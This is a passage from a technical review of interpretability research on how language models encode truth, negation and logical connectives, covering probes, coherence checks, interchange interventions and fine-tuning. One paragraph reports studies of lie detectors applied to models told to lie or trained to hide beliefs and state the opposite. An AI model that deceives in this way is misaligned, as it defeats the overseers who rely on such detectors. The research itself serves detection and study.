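The two-direction account partly supports both sides. The relative lengths of t_G and t_P are properties of the model, and they can determine whether a probe fitted to affirmative statements transfers. But a model with a longer t_P may still have a good t_G, which such a probe misses because affirmative statements alone don't separate the two directions. Bürger and colleagues found a shared truth direction in LLaMA-2-13B-chat, a model on which Bao and colleagues saw transfer fail for two topics. So the failure of such a probe to transfer doesn't establish that a model lacks a consistent truth direction. A better test would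 fit the probe to both affirmative and negated statements on some topics and try it on others.

Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, their probes scored only 53% to 60%. Yet Bürger and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe fitted to affirmative and negated statements on one topic also worked on both kinds of statement on other topics. The choice of layer could explain much of the difference. Levinstein and Herrmann fitted their probes only to layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA-30B, while Bao and colleagues found the clearest separation at layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 of 80 in the largest. Bao and colleagues didn't test LLaMA-30B, so nobody has settled the dispute for that model. Testing probes on its middle layers with the original statements would help.

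Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a more general objection, which success on "not" doesn't answer. Researchers can only label uncontroversial statements, and on those, truth coincides with properties such as being true and commonly believed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, give evidence that such coincidences matter. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and applied eight probes from earlier work. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. They call for training data in which truth no longer coincides with other concepts.

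The trend with model size also needs some caution. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite, the activation probes did much worse. Lying is a different problem from negation, but these results show that a truth probe can improve with scale on one kind of test and remain unreliable on another.

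Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible reason why pretraining would produce a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones, so the truth of the earlier text helps to predict what follows. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later developed a linear separation between true and false. Because this separation is useful for predicting which statements occur together, a truth direction could form without the model learning a general rule for "not".

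### Ranking and coherence

An AUROC above 0.5 is a weak standard for success. A probe that guesses at random would meet it on three topics out of six on average, so four successes mean little unless the values are well above 0.5. If the topics are independent, such a probe would have only a 1 in 64 chance of failing on all six. The zero successes on Llama-2-7B therefore suggest that the probes tended to rank negations backwards.

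Even an AUROC of 1 leaves the negation constraint untested, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives these values:

| Fact | Affirmative | Negated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The true affirmative statement scores 0.9 and the false one 0.6, while the true negation scores 0.5 and the false one 0.4. The AUROC is 1 for each polarity, but neither affirmative statement's score sums to 1 with its negation's. Pooling all four statements would reveal part of the problem, because the false "Paris is in Spain" outranks the true "Paris is not in Spain", which lowers the AUROC to 0.75.

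Bürger and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem. Its truth direction ranked the statements about cities perfectly, but the classifier got about 200 of the 1,496 wrong, all of them false statements that it called true, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia". It made the same kind of error on the negated city statements, where the paper's example is also a false statement. If the classifier calls nearly all true statements true in both sets, then each of these errors is a contradiction, because the classifier accepts both a statement and its negation.

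A probe can also give a statement and its negation nearly consistent values while being inaccurate about which is true. Levinstein and Herrmann fitted contrast-consistent search to pairs of statements and their negations. The probe at layer 60 gave affirmative statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, which sum to 1.003. Within a pair, the sum typically differed from 1 by about 0.07. The probe's accuracy was 55%, because it had mainly learned to detect "not".

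Bürger and colleagues' formula shows where violations come from in a linear probe. The negation constraint requires the totals w·h + b for a statement and its negation to cancel. Adding the two totals gives

w·(μ₁ + μ₂) + 2b + 2τ(w·t_P)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for affirmative and negated statements, and τ is the truth value of the affirmative one. The contribution of t_G has cancelled, as it should. The terms before the last one depend on the threshold and raise or lower every sum alike. The last term appears when the probe partly relies on association, and it pushes the sums for true and false facts in opposite directions. In the Paris example, the totals add up to about 1.8 for France and 0.4 for Spain, so the threshold contributes 1.1 and association contributes plus or minus 0.7. An AUROC calculated separately for each polarity is blind to the threshold, and it registers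 association only if the order of some statements changes.

The researcher measures coherence directly by applying the probability rules to v, the probe's output for each complete sentence, and averaging the violations. For negation, the violation is the distance between v(A) + v(not A) and 1. For conjunction, it is the distance from v(A and B) to the range that v(A) and v(B) allow. For disjunction, it is the distance between v(A or B) and v(A) + v(B) − v(A and B).

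Each average needs a control in which the researcher pairs statements with the wrong negations. In the Paris example, the sums for the correct pairs differ from 1 by 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. Swapping the negations gives sums of 1.4 and 1.0, which also differ from 1 by an average of 0.2. By this measure, the probe is no more coherent on correct pairs than on mismatched ones. Subtracting 0.1 from every value to correct the threshold lowers the average difference to 0.1 for the correct pairs but leaves it at 0.2 for the mismatched ones. The probe does contain some information about negation, but the comparison shows this only after the correction.

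Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues report AUROCs and accuracies instead of violations. Dies and colleagues came closest to measuring violations directly on decoded values, by checking whether a probe's probabilities for statements and conditionals could come from one distribution. Others have measured violations in models' answers. In *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022) gave language models 3,360 sentences with a blank, each the negation of a sentence with a known answer. "Fly" correctly completes "A bird can ...", so a model that also puts "fly" after "A bird cannot" violates negation. BERT-large's top answer was wrong in this way for 13.3% of the sentences, compared with 9.6% for the smaller BERT-base. Larger versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT also did worse than smaller ones. These models date from 2018 and 2019, and Bao and colleagues' results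 on the representations of later models show the opposite trend.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

The negation constraint assumes that every statement is true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that probes should not share this assumption. Their example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. A probe with a single truth direction has to place this statement somewhere between true and false or confidently classify it as one or the other. A value of 0.5 could mean either that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that the probe can't detect it.

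They fitted three probes to each of 16 models, one each for true, false and neither, and combined the results into three probabilities that sum to 1. They report that truth and falsehood are not exact opposites in the activations, and that "neither" has its own signal. Common single-direction probes didn't transfer reliably, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definitions are compatible with the equation P(A) = 1 − P(not A), although they present it as part of the mistaken assumption. They count a statement as neither true nor false when the model's support for it and for its negation both fall below certain thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.8, a statement with support of 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for its negation counts as neither, and the two values still sum to 1. Their results are better evidence about geometry (one direction may not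 be enough) than about whether a model's probabilities should obey the negation rule.

When a statement can be true, false or neither, it should be as likely to be true as its negation is to be false, and both should be equally likely to be neither. The probabilities that A is true and that "not A" is true then sum to 1 minus the probability of "neither". For a statement about an invented city, a sum of 0.1 could be coherent, but a sum above 1 would still violate the rule.

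### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also fitted the four probes to all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the affirmative ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe achieved an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. The probes transferred noticeably better to conjunctions than to disjunctions for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret. Bürger and colleagues had similarly found that their truth direction, learned without any compound statements, separated true compound statements from false ones.

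These results are weaker evidence of logic than they appear, because a probe could score an AUROC of 1 on "and" sentences and on "or" sentences without distinguishing the two words. It would only need to count how many parts of a sentence are true. True conjunctions have two true parts and false ones have at most one, while true disjunctions have at least one and false ones have none. The count therefore ranks every true sentence above every false one within each set.

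Counting could also explain some of the difference between conjunction and disjunction. Bürger and colleagues, who supplied the original datasets, made each part of a conjunction true with a probability of about 0.71, so that half of the conjunctions are true. Of the false ones, 17% have no true part, which puts them two true parts away from a true conjunction and makes them easier for a counting probe to distinguish. For most topics, a disjunction gives two answers to the same question, such as whether the city of Malacca is in Malaysia or Vietnam, so at most one part can be true. True and false disjunctions then always differ by one true part. If the readings are noisy, a counting probe will therefore do slightly better on conjunctions, regardless of how the model represents "or".

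Accuracy with a single threshold is a stricter measure. With a threshold of two, a probe that counts true parts classifies every conjunction correctly but only half of these disjunctions. With a threshold of one, it classifies every disjunction correctly but only 59% of the conjunctions. Its accuracy over both sets together can't exceed about 79%.

The most direct test is to join the same two statements with each connective. "Paris is in France and Lyon is in Spain" is false, while "Paris is in France or Lyon is in Spain" is true, though each has exactly one true part. A probe that gives the second sentence a higher value must be responding to the connective. The probe should be fitted without compound statements. Otherwise it could learn to count the true parts, add one for "or", and require a total of two, which always gives the right answer. A linear probe can learn this rule by itself,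 but it can't compute negation from separate features for "not" and the truth of the negated statement.

Compounds that contain "not" are harder still, because "not" must apply to the right part. "Paris is not in Spain and Lyon is in France" has no single polarity. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024) studied how far the influence of "not" extends in frozen BERT and RoBERTa models. Its classifiers could tell whether a sentence contained "not" from the activation of another, randomly chosen word, with 72% to 77% accuracy. They did slightly better when that word was in the part of the sentence that "not" applies to, even at the same distance from "not". However, a control showed that other words are also easier to detect from within their own clause, so the models may only be tracking clause boundaries.

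### Connectives as linear operators

A truth probe reduces each sentence to one number. An older approach is to look for a single operation that turns the whole vector for A into the vector for "not A". Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, tried this on a network that was trained to play a communication game and never saw any language. One half of the network received a scene of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and produced a message of 64 numbers. The other half received the message and the unmarked scene and had to identify the targets.

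Andreas and Klein matched messages to human descriptions, such as "all the green objects", by checking whether both picked out the same objects in many other scenes. They then collected pairs of messages f and f′ whose matching descriptions were negations of each other, and found the matrix N that minimised the total of |Nf − f′|². For "and" and "or", they fitted a separate matrix M for each, so that Mf + Mf′ approximated the message for the combination. They tested these operations on new messages by feeding the result to the second half of the network.

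| Operation | Agreement with logic on single objects | Agreement on every object in every scene |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 97% | 45% |
| Disjunction | 92% | 19% |
| Conjunction | 90% | 37% |

Scores in the right-hand column are much lower because a single wrong object in any scene counts as a failure. A random guess agrees on 50% of single objects and on essentially no complete sets of scenes. Negation works well for a linear operation, and in the plots it roughly reflects messages through a central point. Applying a reflection twice returns the original message, just as "not not A" is equivalent to A.

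Linear operations can't capture "and" and "or" exactly, whatever the network has learned. "A and A" and "A or A" both mean the same as A, so for either operation Mf + Mf must equal f, where f is the message for A. This makes M half of the identity matrix. Both operations would then average two messages, and "A and B" would be indistinguishable from "A or B". Andreas and Klein could therefore fit only approximate matrices, and they note that these functions are not linear everywhere. The network was also trained to describe sets of objects, many of which people naturally describe with "not", "and" or "or", so its structure doesn't show what a language model would learn from text.

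## Whether the model uses the structure a probe finds

Andreas and Klein fed their transformed messages back into the network, which showed whether the rest of it responded as logic predicts. A truth probe's accuracy doesn't show this, because the probe is a separate classifier and the model never receives its output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, point out that the information a probe reads isn't guaranteed to play a causal role in the network's behaviour.

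A model might use a truth direction to predict which statements occur together, but answer "Is Paris in France?" from how often the two names appear together. Changing the activation along that direction would then leave the answer unchanged. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers keep the weights fixed, change the activation at one layer, run the remaining layers and compare the new output with the original.

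### Erasing and steering

Erasing a feature removes whatever a linear probe reads from the activation. If the probe's direction w has length 1, the researcher replaces h with

h − (w·h)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 2. Subtracting 2w from h gives a new activation, (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with w is 0. When the component along w is removed from every statement's activation in this way, all statements have the same reading along w, so if the model's accuracy falls, its answers may have depended on that direction.

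Erasing the probe's direction w can mislead whether or not accuracy falls. Accuracy might stay high because the model has another copy of the truth value at a different token, or computes it again in a later layer. It might fall because the model stores something else along w, or because any change of that size does damage. The researcher should also erase random directions to check for such damage. Erasure is also a poor test of whether the model obeys logic, because it could move the probabilities of "Paris is in France" and its negation to 0.5 each, and they would still sum to 1 as logic requires.

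Steering replaces the activation h with h + αw, where a positive α pushes it towards "true" and a negative α towards "false". Marks and Tegmark report that intervening on a model's activations could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

A push along w might just make the model more likely to say "yes", whatever the question. One way to check is to give the model the sentence "Paris is in France.", steer the activation at the full stop towards "false", and then ask a question about the sentence. If the model uses w as a truth value, the probability of "yes" should fall for "Is that true?" and rise for "Is that false?". If w only promotes the word "yes", both probabilities would move the same way.

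The researcher also has to choose α, and a large α can create an activation that no sentence produces. Interchange interventions avoid this choice by taking the new value from the model's own activations on another input.

### An interchange intervention on an "and" circuit

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs A and B are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two internal values:

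h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B

h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers match the truth table for "and". A probe would also do perfectly, since h₁ is above 0.25 exactly when A is true, and h₂ is above 0.25 exactly when B is true. The natural hypothesis is that the network stores A in h₁ and B in h₂, then combines them with "and". An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

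1. Choose a base input, here A = 0 and B = 1, and a source input, here A = 1 and B = 0.
2. Run the hypothesised algorithm on the base, but replace its value for A with the source's value. It now computes "true and true", so the predicted output is "true".
3. Run the network on the base, but replace h₁ with its value from the source. The total is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the observed output is "false".

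The prediction fails because the network relies on small contributions that the hypothesis leaves out and the intervention removes. When both inputs are true, the main terms add up to only 0.95. Two extra contributions of 0.05 each bring the total to 1.05, just enough for the network to answer "true".

There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and two values to swap, which makes 32 interventions. The network agrees with the algorithm on 26 of them, or 81.25%, but a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts "false" in 24 cases. Of the eight cases where the algorithm predicts "true", the network gets only two right. In both, the base and source are identical, so the swap changes nothing.

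### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two always give the same output. This depends on an alignment, which maps each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. In the "and" circuit, the alignment matched A with h₁ and B with h₂. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

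Large networks rarely store one variable in one neuron. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation R of the activation space that puts the variable into a few coordinates. The intervened activation is

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh(base) + m ∘ Rh(source)]

Here m is 1 for the coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the others, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The method rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates back. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R to make the model's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

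*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher chooses the algorithm before searching for it in the network. The search can test only algorithms that someone has thought of. It can also fit data much more flexibly than a linear probe, since for activations of 4,096 numbers the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries and the probe has only 4,097 adjustable numbers. Agreement on the pairs used to fit the matrix is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

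### Price comparisons in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say "yes" only if the amount was within the range. Prices were between $0.00 and $9.99, and the ranges were $2.50 to $7.50 wide. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

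Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. One checks whether the amount is above the lower limit and below the upper limit, then joins the two results with "and". Suppose the base question is whether $7 is between $2 and $6, and the source question is whether $5 is between $3 and $8. In the base, "above the lower limit" is true and "below the upper limit" is false, so the answer is "no". In the source, both are true, so copying "below the upper limit" from the source should change the base's answer to "yes".

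They used an extension called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and searched seven layers and a range of token positions. The table shows the highest agreement they found and the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best agreement | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
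| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms with true-or-false variables did much better than the others. They are compatible because the first describes part of the second. The second algorithm's result supports the claim that Alpaca combines two internal truth values as "and" requires, at least when comparing prices.

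The alignments also transferred. A rotation fitted to the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51, slightly higher than on the original range. Agreement fell only to 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the prompt, or when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These tests matter because agreement reached 0.69 at some positions even in a LLaMA-7B with random weights, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. The search could even make that network favour "dog" and "give" as its two answers. But the random network's agreement dropped to zero in all the transfer tests.

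Some of the agreement may still come from the fitted rotation. The best score, 0.90, is higher than Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the two-variable algorithm still reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts but narrowly misses the right answer, and that an intervention can put the model in a better state. The rotation may also partly solve the task itself, since they fitted it to produce correct outputs. The scores are the best of three fitting runs, and because Alpaca was instruction-tuned, they don't show what pretraining alone produced.

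A low score would not have ruled out an algorithm either. Wu and colleagues note that the search could miss variables that a model stores in a highly nonlinear way.

### The same agreement as a training loss

Interchange intervention training turns this test into a way of teaching. Geiger and colleagues choose an algorithm and decide in advance where the network should store each variable. They then perform interchange interventions during training and minimise

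Σ Loss(algorithm's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

where the sum covers pairs of base and source inputs. Distributed alignment search minimises the same kind of sum, but with a different part adjustable.

| | Distributed alignment search | Interchange intervention training |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Fixed | Adjusted |
| Alignment | Adjusted | Fixed |
| Meaning of high agreement on new pairs | A map of the permitted kind makes the existing network behave like the algorithm | Training has made the network behave like the algorithm at the chosen location |

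Studying a model and training it are close in practice. With *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, a researcher can switch from studying a model to training it by enabling gradients on the model's own weights.

For the "and" circuit, Geiger and colleagues made a single training update using a failed interchange. The weight of A in h₁ rose from 0.45 to about 0.50, the weight of B in h₂ rose from 0.50 to about 0.55, and the final step changed slightly. After the update, the swap that had given −0.05 gave about 0.13, so the network answered "true". Agreement rose from 81.25% to 100%, but the answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same, so testing only those answers could not have detected the change.

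A similar contrast appears in BERT. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Their algorithm first computes a variable, the relation between the verb phrases, and then uses it to compute the relation between the whole sentences. Adding more training examples made BERT's answers perfect, but its agreement with the algorithm remained very low. Interchange training brought both accuracy and agreement close to 100% when they placed the variable in layer 6 or later. The low agreement doesn't prove that the BERT trained without it lacked the variable, since that model might have stored the variable somewhere else.

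Geiger and colleagues also compared their method with training that only makes a variable readable. They gave an image network a grid of four handwritten digits, where the top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. They trained one version of the network on the task together with linear classifiers that read each digit from its activations, and the gradient updated both the network and the classifiers. The test used digits in positions where they had not appeared in training.

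| Training | Correct answers on the test | Interchange agreement on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| With readable digits | 0% | 20.5% |
| Interchange | 93.9% | 94.9% |

Here, pressure to make the digits readable did not help the network use them properly in new positions. But in a navigation task, the same kind of pressure raised agreement on new colour combinations from 44% to 68%, so readability and proper use can occur together.

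High agreement after interchange training is good evidence about how the trained network works. The interchange loss acts on the computation that leads to the model's answers, unlike losses that penalise the answers themselves. But high agreement gives no reason to think that a network would develop the same structure from ordinary text. Testing that requires searching for the structure in a frozen pretrained model, and the result depends on which alignments the search permits.

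### The non-linear representation dilemma

The "and" circuit shows how much the alignment matters. The combination (0.5h₁ − 0.05h₂)/0.2225 gives A exactly, and (0.45h₂ − 0.05h₁)/0.2225 gives B. If the researcher swaps these combinations instead of h₁ and h₂, the network always ends up in the state that the corresponding ordinary input would produce, so agreement is 100% without any change to the weights. The map that produces these combinations is slightly more flexible than a rotation, and no rotation achieves the same result.

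Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, took this to its limit. They proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
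- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute any variable that an algorithm would compute from that input. After a swap, the map can select an activation that makes the network give the required output. The argument resembles Pimentel and colleagues' objection to probes, and Pimentel also co-wrote this paper.

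Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a logical example in which a map can supply the missing computation. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. The natural algorithm computes S₁, whether the objects in the first pair are the same, and S₂, whether those in the second pair are, then checks whether S₁ equals S₂. Another circuit computes S₁ and the final answer Y directly from the four objects, with no variable for S₂. But S₂ is true exactly when S₁ equals Y, so a map that includes this comparison can make the circuit appear to store S₂.

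The theorem covers only networks that solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested some that don't, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one true-or-false variable, which records the order of the names. With a neural network as the alignment map, agreement reached 100% for models of every size with random weights, though none of these models could do the task.

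With an eight-layer map, agreement for the 410-million-parameter model was close to perfect throughout pretraining, so the complexity of the map was more informative than the highest score. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect agreement only as pretraining went on. A linear map came close only at the end, and its agreement roughly followed the model's accuracy, which began to rise after about 3,000 training steps. Pretraining therefore seems to have made the variable easier to find and manipulate.

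This is one reason to restrict the search to linear maps. Another is that later layers can easily use linearly readable values. Geiger, Harding and Icard say there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that their results favour linearity but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps may learn part of the task too.

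Testing whether a map generalises is a more direct safeguard. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The maps for Pythia worked on unseen texts containing familiar names, but agreement was low when the names in the test differed from those in training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a strange map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that some such implementations explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in situations not used to fit the map. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

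For negation, the algorithm might store the truth of "Paris is in France" and then reverse it when the sentence contains "not". A researcher could fit a linear map to sentences about cities and test it on sentences about chemical symbols, with "isn't" in place of "not". Repeating the procedure on a network with random weights would show how much agreement the map can produce by itself. If agreement stays high after the change of topic and wording in the pretrained model but not in the random network, that would be good evidence that the pretrained model handles negation this way.

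### How pretrained models process "not"

Researchers can also trace a computation without fitting an alignment map. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model answered correctly if it preferred the right one of two candidate words. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" moved the model's preference in the right direction, whether or not its answer changed.

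| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models nearly always reacted to "not", but often too weakly to change their answer. A model might favour "bird" over another animal by 20 to 1 after "An animal that can fly is a", and by only 2 to 1 after "An animal that cannot fly is a", so it would still answer "bird" both times. High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a model processes negation, because anything that weakened its original preference would count as sensitivity.

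The last column of the table gives stronger evidence. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens. From a chosen layer onwards, Zhou and colleagues let attention bring information to the end of the prompt only from the first token. This improved every model's accuracy on negated prompts, so the late layers had been overriding a partly correct computation with a shortcut based on association. For each model, they chose the starting layer that gave the highest accuracy, so the improvement is somewhat larger than it would be on new prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong.

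To find the computation itself, they blocked attention in a few layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they blocked layers around 14, rose when they blocked layers around 17, and changed little when they blocked much later layers. They also copied attention outputs from the affirmative prompt into the run on the negated one and counted how often the model switched to the affirmative answer. This test, a form of interchange intervention, also pointed to the middle layers.

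Zhou and colleagues describe the process in three steps. Early attention copies information about "not" to the word it negates, where a linear classifier can detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention in the middle layers brings a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, and later parts of the network promote words that fit this representation.

The middle layers could handle negation by suppressing the negated concept or by constructing an alternative to it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues converted the attention outputs into scores for words. For "not gas" the outputs promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". Using another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check the words, they found that some promoted words were related to the negated phrase for over 80% of the prompts, and some suppressed words were related to the original concept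 for over 30%. With nine layers and ten promoted words from each, some matches would arise by chance. But both kinds of match were most frequent at layer 14, where the interventions also had a large effect.

The detailed analysis used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without instruction tuning, so it is evidence about what pretraining produces. Checkpoints of OLMo-2 also suggest that the shortcut arises during pretraining. The model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage, but its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining, then recovered and levelled off near 50%.

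This mechanism may differ from logical negation, which reverses a statement's truth value without choosing an alternative. Moving from "not gas" to "solid" replaces a concept with one of its alternatives, but something that isn't a gas could also be a liquid. Zhou and colleagues tested how models complete phrases, so their results don't show whether the same middle layers also reverse the truth value of "Paris is in France", or whether the probabilities of that statement and its negation sum to 1.

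## Fine-tuning: new logic or logic already there

Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 answered 50.5% of their negated prompts correctly, and 67.8% when they blocked attention in its late layers. If a developer instead fine-tuned the model on sentences with "not" and its accuracy rose to, say, 90%, that would count as teaching in the sense used so far, because the training changed the weights and reduced the errors. But blocking attention achieved some of the same improvement without changing any weights, so that part of the ability already existed and fine-tuning would only have elicited it. The rest may be new, or it may have existed in a form that blocking attention doesn't bring out.

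### How much help the base model needs

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question. Fine-tuning elicits an ability if the base model can already show it with modest help, such as a better prompt, several attempts or a small change to its activations. It adds an ability if no such help is enough. One way to measure this is the share of the improvement that the help achieves by itself:

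(accuracy with help − base accuracy) / (accuracy after training − base accuracy)

For Llama, this is (67.8 − 50.5) / (90 − 50.5), or about 44%.

How much of a fine-tuned model's logical ability counts as already there depends on how much help the base model is allowed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, producing one particular 100-token proof this way would take about 10^511 attempts. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a much better claim to being able to prove theorems than a random token generator does, but there is no obvious place to draw a line between the two. The kind of help matters too, because a prompt that explains De Morgan's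 laws may itself teach them. A claim that training elicited an ability should therefore specify what help the base model needed.

### Probing before and after

Chen and Gao (2021), in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to the base and fine-tuned versions of five models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families. They tested for information that symbolic reasoning programs need, such as which phrases make two sentences contradict each other (for example, "haven't beaten anybody yet" and "Italy defeats Germany"). A small neural network found such phrases in the frozen base models' activations with 91% to 93% accuracy, compared with at most 42% from fixed word vectors. Fine-tuning was therefore not necessary for this information. However, a linear probe scored only 48% to 59% on four of the five models, so whether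 the information was "already there" depends partly on the probe.

Chen and Gao then probed versions of the models that had been through fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a large collection of entailment problems. They tested three kinds of information that the base models encoded weakly:

- Sentiment: "It was terrible!" supports "Brielle did not like the restaurant".
- Relational knowledge: a current NBA star plays in the NBA.
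- Monotonicity: whether a sentence stays true when a word becomes more general or more specific. "Some dogs bark" entails "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't entail "no animals bark".

| Information | Best fixed word vectors | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 51% | 63–67% | 76–80% |
| Relational knowledge | 52% | 69–73% | 80–90% |
| Monotonicity | 52% | 50–66% | 58–69% |

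Chen and Gao conclude that fine-tuning taught the models the first two but not monotonicity, which is the closest of the three to formal logic. On monotonicity, four of the models gained about 3 points and RoBERTa-base gained 9. Chen and Gao suggest that MultiNLI may contain too few examples of monotonicity.

Training may raise a probe's score by moving existing information to where the probe reads, so a higher score doesn't prove that the information is new. Pirozelli and colleagues probed their fine-tuned RoBERTa models layer by layer. Accuracy stayed close to the base model's through the lower and middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. They take this as a sign that the models had learned features specific to each dataset. But fine-tuning had trained the models to put their answers in the one token that the probes read, and other tokens could already have held relevant information.

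Probing a model before and after fine-tuning is most useful when the first probe succeeds. If a simple probe can already decode a property from the base model, fine-tuning didn't create it. If the first probe fails, the property may still have been there in a form that the probe missed.

### Pretrained and randomly initialised networks

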